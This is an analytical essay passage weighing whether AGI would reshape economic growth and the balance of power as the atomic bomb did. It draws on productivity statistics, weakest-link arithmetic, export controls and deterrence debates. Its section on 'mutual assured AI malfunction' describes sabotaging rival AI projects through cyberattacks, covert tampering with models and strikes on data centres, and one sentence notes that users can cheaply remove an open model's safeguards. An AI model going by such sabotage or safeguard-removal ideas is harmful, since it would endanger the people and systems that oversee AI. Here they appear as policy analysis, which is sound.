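How intensively people use AI matters more, and those figures are much lower. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, a higher share than in the Census data, probably because the questions and the mix of firms differ. But the executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous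 three years.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. This is twice what Acemoglu predicted for ten years, although the two measures of productivity aren't quite the same. A 1.4% gain is still far too little to notice in most firms. The executives also expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%. The Census Bureau has found almost no effect on jobs so far. In its survey from the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of businesses said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said AI had reduced it, and the rest reported no change.

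National productivity figures are more encouraging but harder to interpret. American output per hour rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In the third quarter alone it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. The Bureau had first estimated growth at 2.1% for the year, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and 3.6% for the quarter, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). One good quarter is weak evidence of an AI boom when a revision can add more than a percentage point to its growth.

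Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year over the previous 12 years. AI might account for some of the improvement, but the period began three years before ChatGPT, and the average since 1947 is 2.2%. CSIS found that the recent boom disappeared after adjusting for how hard firms were working their staff and equipment. AI could therefore be adding a few tenths of a percentage point a year, or nothing. The evidence does show that AI was not yet transforming the American economy in 2025 and early 2026, though the strongest models are too new to have had much effect.

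### The weakest link

Suppose a company has 100 workers. Eighty do desk work and 20 install equipment, and every order needs both. AI then makes all the desk work free. If the 80 desk workers do nothing else, the company can't complete any more orders, because it still has only 20 installers. If all 80 retrain as installers, it has 100 of them and can complete five times as many orders. It can't do better than that while each installation takes as long as before:

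largest possible increase = 1 / (1 − share of work that becomes free) = 1 / 0.2 = 5

This is the weakest-link argument. The same calculation applies to a whole economy, and the result depends on what AI can't do:

| Share of work AI makes free | Largest increase in output | Growth per year if it takes 10 years | Growth per year if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 7% | 2% |
| 80% | 5 times | 17% | 6% |
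| 95% | 20 times | 35% | 11% |

A fivefold increase would be enormous, even though people usually cite weak links as a reason to expect modest growth. The limit also rises steeply as automation approaches 100%. Going from 80% to 95% automation covers only another 15% of the original work but quadruples the maximum. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes research on both sides. Jones (2026) stresses that weak links could prevent the acceleration people expect from automation, while another recent model allows runaway growth despite them if automation advances fast enough.

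Anthropic (2026) estimated how much weak links would reduce its original figure of 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. After allowing for tasks that Claude fails at, the figure falls to 1.2 points for people who use its chatbot and 1.0 for businesses that build Claude into their own software. Anthropic then assumed that workers can't easily replace one part of a job with more of another. For example, a teacher who plans lessons faster still has to spend the same time in the classroom. With both adjustments, the gain falls to 0.8 points for chatbot users and 0.6 for businesses. If workers could instead concentrate on the tasks that AI speeds up most, the gain would be 2.2 to 2.6 points before allowing for failures. So the structure of people's jobs can matter more than how often the AI succeeds.

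Testing may limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI helps a laboratory come up with ten times as many hypotheses but each experiment takes as long as before, most of them will have to wait to be tested. The laboratory still gains something, because it can choose better ideas to test.

People sometimes make an AI's work worse. In Merali's experiment, graders marked written and analytical work out of seven. People working alone averaged 3.5, and the best models working alone scored above 6. People working with AI scored about 4.3 whichever model they had, so those with the best models did worse than the models alone. This suggests that some companies could gain by removing people from certain tasks, and competition will push them to try. But these were short, self-contained tasks, and employers often want a person to check the result because somebody has to answer for mistakes.

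AGI would remove most weak links in desk work, more or less by definition. It would leave physical work, tests that take a fixed time, and services that customers want from a person. Robots could take over much of the physical work, but most definitions of AGI don't require them. Epoch AI cites an analysis by Damon Binder in which an economy with plentiful robot labour doubles its solar power within weeks. Epoch AI also complains that people have thought much more about how capable AI might become than about how hard particular technologies would be to build. Without research on that difficulty, nobody can say whether the last 5% of tasks would delay growth for two years or for fifty.

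### Comparisons with past growth

Past transformations were much slower than many of these estimates. The multiples below are for income per person and come from Wachter and Wachter.

| Episode | Length | Income multiplied by | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's first Industrial Revolution, 1760–1840 | 80 years | 1.7 | 0.7% |
| America's second Industrial Revolution, 1870–1920 | 50 years | 2.4 | 1.8% |
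| China, 1990–2020 | 30 years | 10 | 8% |

China grew so fast partly because it could adopt technologies and methods that richer countries had already developed. Britain had to invent many of its own, and its growth was so slow that it would barely stand out in modern statistics. Anthropic's lowest estimate, 0.6 percentage points of extra growth a year, is close to Britain's rate. If AI's effect lasted as long as early industrialisation, it could therefore be as large, even while economists disagreed about whether it existed.

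Economic output is also an imperfect measure of what AI changes. If AI made good legal advice free, people would be better off, but spending on lawyers would fall. Epoch AI quotes a warning that full automation could coincide with a fall in measured growth. It also points out that output figures wouldn't show whether AI had made an especially dangerous weapon possible.

AGI could have a larger economic impact than nuclear energy with only a small effect on growth. The world's reactors produce electricity worth about $270 billion a year, or 0.25% of world output. AGI would exceed that if it raised world growth by slightly more than 0.025 percentage points a year for ten years. Even Acemoglu's estimate would be nearly three times nuclear energy's contribution if it applied to the whole world. If it applied only to the United States, it would be about $220 billion, slightly less than the value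 of the reactors' electricity. OpenAI and Anthropic already have combined annualised revenue of about $130 billion, so AI may overtake nuclear energy within a few years whether or not anyone builds AGI.

Matching the British Industrial Revolution within a decade would be far harder. AI alone would have to raise income per person by about 5.5% a year. By the weakest-link formula, AI would have to make at least 41% of all work free in that time, and the people who used to do that work would have to move into other useful work just as quickly. Today's adoption figures give little reason to expect this by 2036, unless AI does much of the work of adapting businesses to it.

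## Whether AGI would shift power between states as the bomb did

AGI could change the economy slowly and still matter as much as the bomb did, because the bomb mattered for its effect on power between states. Officials and strategists who compare the two usually have that kind of effect in mind.

### Who makes the comparison

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument that AGI would shift power between states as the bomb did. In the chapter "IV. The Project", he predicted that the American government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought AGI would be "more like nukes than the internet", and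 that superintelligence would probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. In his view, start-ups couldn't protect the technology from Chinese spies, and no chief executive should command it.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says people in Silicon Valley had been discussing a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before that. Officials soon took up the idea. In a 2024 report quoted by Gibbons, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Used this way, the comparison is mainly an argument for urgency and government support.

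Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checked the predictions in May 2026 and found no merger, no trillions from Congress and no coalition of democracies, though some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later. Money is probably not the obstacle. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that by the end of 2027 a national project could reach a scale of training that might otherwise take until the end of the decade. The project would cost a smaller share of GDP each year than the Apollo programme did. Companies already spend several times that share on data centres, so the government would mainly be pooling chips that companies had bought.

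Others use the comparison to argue for international control. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Hassabis and Altman have both cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a model for regulating AI. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, uses the example of the bomb's makers to explain why people at AI companies keep working on something they think might destroy civilisation.

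*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works usually justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale. They also list large differences: AI is software, private companies lead its development, and governments don't agree about its dangers the way they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because most uses of AI aren't weapons.

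Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because people can also learn from history what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. According to one work Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in America's lead. A treaty that froze AI development while one country was ahead would probably meet the same objection, whether or not AGI turned out to be as powerful as the bomb. But the review can't show that AGI would matter as much as the bomb, since Hatz included only works that already treated nuclear history as worth learning from.

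Tooze thinks familiar history reassures people too much. Anyone who mentions the Manhattan Project knows that it succeeded and that the West went on to win the Cold War, so the comparison implies a happy ending. He notices that people talk about the project more than about Hiroshima, and he worries that they underestimate how new the present situation is. This seems a fair criticism of officials who promise a second Manhattan Project, but less fair to Aschenbrenner, who was trying to alarm his readers. A comparison can be too comforting and still be accurate, so the two cases have to be compared one feature at a time.

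### Whether everyone would know

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in secret in 1949, and the United States found out within weeks because aircraft with paper filters had collected radioactive dust. Some senior officials still refused to believe that the American monopoly was over until they saw more evidence. Iskander Rehman, who tells this story in Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, does not expect governments to have a comparable way to detect superintelligence, which they might recognise only gradually and long after it first existed.

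Rivals can still learn about each other's progress, though, because they can test any model that a company sells, and large data centres are hard to hide. *America's Superintelligence Project* says it is almost certain that Chinese intelligence has penetrated all the leading American laboratories. But companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a while, and a worried government would most want to see those models.

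Governments also act on beliefs that may be wrong, as Karl Mueller points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by different experts. A country that wrongly thought its rival was about to get a decisive weapon might attack to prevent it. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the long period of uncertainty is the main danger, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is itself the danger because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Openness would reduce the uncertainty that worries Kreps without requiring a faster race.

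The lack of a visible test would also make AGI harder to use as a threat. A government that wanted to frighten a rival might have to demonstrate its AGI, for instance by breaking into a military network, and the demonstration would show the rival what to repair.

### Whether it would act at once

Japan surrendered within days of the Nagasaki bomb. Rehman expects even a very powerful AI to take longer to have an effect, because countries would have to learn to use it. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* compares the danger from AI to nuclear winter rather than to a sudden nuclear attack.

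But the bomb's full effects took years too. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (2026) ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), the Arabic version of a *Financial Times* column, Tooze notes that the first bombs could destroy cities but not civilisations. The threat to humanity came with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. To match the nuclear breakthroughs, AGI would have to transform relations between states, but it could take perhaps ten or fifteen years to do so.

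Armed forces are already using AI that falls short of AGI. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, the software company Palantir's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute this to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The war shows that AI can speed up the choice of targets, but that targets chosen faster can still be wrong. It is weak evidence on whether AI could reverse a balance of power, because the United States was already far stronger than Iran.

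AI has also made cyberattacks cheaper. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate was about eight times higher than in the spring, though AI wasn't necessarily behind all the breaches. The British agency said the methods weren't new and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. These effects arrived within months, but they didn't especially favour powerful states, since many attackers used cheap models that anyone could download.

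### Whether one country could keep it

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, whereas Chinese AI developers are perhaps only four months behind American ones. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) writes that AGI could reshape international security as much as the bomb did, but that it is too late for governments to monopolise AI.

One reason is that AI is easier to copy than nuclear technology. A model's weights are a computer file, whereas moving reactors, centrifuges and nuclear fuel across a border tends to attract attention. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) adds that almost nothing can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly, and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards. Hatz reports that Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that the key ideas behind powerful AI would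 leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind.

Chips are easier to control because, like enriched uranium, they are physical objects that few organizations can make. But inspectors who find bomb-grade uranium know what it is for, because ordinary nuclear power doesn't use it. Klyman and Piliero observe that the same AI system could help scientists develop a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent, and an inspector who counted its chips couldn't tell which. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* asks Aschenbrenner which hard step the United States could stop China from reproducing. Advanced chips are probably the best answer, but a shortage of them has so far only slowed Chinese developers.

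A short lead could still become decisive if AI took over AI research. If a rival stayed four months behind while progress became ten times as fast, the leader would be ahead by 40 months of progress at the old rate, nearly as long as the American nuclear monopoly. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives such acceleration as a reason to expect that one country could gain unrivalled dominance. However, METR's central estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was about twofold. The example also assumes that the rival can't steal the newest model. Even a rival that failed to steal it would have AI as good as the leader's was four months earlier, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb at all until 1949.

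### What changes when companies sell it

Governments have never let anyone else own nuclear weapons. By Klyman and Piliero's count, companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two.

Gibbons sees one useful parallel between an American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, and the head of an AI company, who can likewise make a decision that eventually harms millions of people. But a nuclear launch would kill people directly within half an hour, whereas releasing a model does harm only through what its users do with it. She quotes two other experts who say nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to releasing such a capability to the public. Public release also affects power between states. If foreign governments and companies can rent the best American model, the United States gains revenue and the option of cutting them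 off, but much less of a military advantage than if it kept the model to itself.

The American government has begun to use that option. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the executive order on testing new models disclaims any licensing requirement. The government is therefore more involved than when Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's predictions, three weeks before the order to Anthropic.

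China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies in October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already released as open source and doesn't cover access through websites and apps. Both governments now treat frontier AI as strategically important, but they still let companies sell it to foreigners, so their approach is much closer to how they handle advanced chips than to how they handle nuclear warheads.

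Tooze stresses the conflicts of interest this creates. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risks and called for a slower pace, people immediately suspected them of wanting regulations that would protect their businesses. Military contractors had conflicts of interest too. The United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996, and Tooze says contractors worked hard to keep Washington on alert so that the money would continue. But the government, as the customer, could decide what to buy. An AI company can develop a strategically important model for commercial reasons before any government has asked for one. That makes AI harder to control than the bomb was, though we can't infer from this how much AGI would change the balance of power.

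### Whether AGI could undo nuclear deterrence

AGI would shift that balance most dramatically if it made nuclear weapons useless. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the same collection as Kreps and Mueller, argues that it probably couldn't. To do that, a country would need either to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could fire them, or to stop nearly all of them from arriving.

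A successful first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of separate steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Take an invented enemy with 500 nuclear weapons, each of which the attacker destroys or misses independently of the others:

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
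|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 0.05 | 95% |

An attacker that was 99.9% effective would still have a 39% chance of facing retaliation. The attacker also couldn't be sure of the 99.9% figure, because AGI would have no data from real attacks to estimate it from.

The arithmetic is less reassuring if the failures aren't independent. A cyberattack on the enemy's command system might disable every weapon at once. Fearon answers that countries can disconnect these systems from outside networks much more thoroughly, and that damage to communications would be temporary. AI might also make submarines easier to find, for example by detecting tiny disturbances in the water. Rehman expects it to help submarines hide as well, with decoys and fake signals much more convincing than today's.

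A perfect defence looks even harder. An enemy could fire missiles that change direction unpredictably, surround them with decoys, or smuggle small bombs into the country in advance, as people already smuggle drugs. Fearon admits that AGI could overcome all this if it could control people's minds, but he regards that as fanciful and thinks mind control might then be a bigger problem than nuclear weapons.

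Even enormous wealth from AGI wouldn't let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A much richer America would face the same risk of losing cities if it invaded.

This argument is convincing for AI of roughly human ability, but less so for superintelligence, since nobody can list the methods that a far more capable system might invent. Fearon calls unlimited speculation of this kind "Calvinball", after a game in which the players make up the rules. He is right that it can't guide policy, but surprises remain possible. He also accepts that better first-strike weapons could make a crisis more dangerous, even if they would probably fail.

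Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so Fearon's argument applies to them only if a nuclear power is willing to defend them. He agrees that AGI could help an attacker take territory from such countries, particularly through better targeting and cyberattacks on military systems. But he guesses that the defender would usually benefit more, because attacking troops have to cross open ground. The war in Iran is an early example of AI helping a nuclear power against a non-nuclear one.

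### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If a country did expect a rival's AI to overpower it, it might try to sabotage the rival's project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, because it would deter each side from trying to build superintelligence alone. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or secret tampering with a model and escalate to destroying data centres or chip supplies.

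Delaney breaks the prediction into three premises, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

1. China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70% likely).
2. If so, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 25%

These are his personal estimates. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%, so he considers this kind of deterrence possible but not likely.

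AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM requires countries to see how close their rivals are to superintelligence, which is harder than MAIM's supporters acknowledge. There is also no obvious line that a rival must not cross, because computing capacity and AI's share of research both grow gradually. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which flights into NATO airspace would be shot down, but it is presumably more careful than it would be if NATO never fired. A saboteur could also start with small attacks, which would show the other side where the limits were.

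The threat may also lack credibility. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr examined the proposal for the research organisation RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and one of them later argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat isn't credible without nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only missile attacks would be left, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. The tight security that Aschenbrenner wants could therefore leave only the most dangerous forms of sabotage. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might even prefer data centres with imperfect security, in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people.

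In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to such critics by repeating their argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. That may be true, but a strong motive for sabotage doesn't produce a stable peace. Under MAIM, a country has to attack first, based on uncertain intelligence about unfinished software, whereas in Cold War deterrence it had to carry out its threat only after a nuclear attack, which would be hard to mistake.

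### Whether AGI could exceed the bomb

The best argument that AGI would matter more than the bomb is that AGI, unlike the bomb, could invent other things. It could work on drones, medicines, codes and its own successors. Aschenbrenner imagines a century of technological progress within a few years. If anything like that happened in only one country, that country would have an advantage in every kind of weapon and in the economy that paid for them.

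However, inventing a weapon often costs much less than producing it. Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's spending. Replacing every scientist there with AGI would have saved time, but the United States would still have needed the factories that enriched uranium and made plutonium. Fearon argues that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm would require production lines, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. He suspects that the greatest military benefit would go to whichever country used AGI to reform its arms industry.

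AGI would have its fastest effects where a weapon needs little industry, as in code-breaking. In November 2026 Anthropic published results that an internal Claude model had found on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. One paper described a new attack, and three supported the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break the American standards but will probably be improved. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use led American officials to urge a faster switch to newer systems, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

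A government that could secretly read its rivals' messages would have an advantage that bombs could not give it. But it would lose much of that advantage once the rivals found out and changed their codes. Anthropic announced its results, so every country can now prepare for better attacks.

Fearon worries less about AGI helping states to conquer each other than about it helping individuals and small groups to make weapons of mass destruction. Terrorists would still have to produce and deliver most biological or chemical agents in large quantities, which is difficult, but a highly infectious disease could spread by itself. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually cooperated to stop nuclear weapons from spreading because this made both safer. Fearon thinks the United States and China may have a similar interest in restricting AI that can engineer pathogens. They would find it much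 harder to check each other's compliance, because the same research produces vaccines and medicines.
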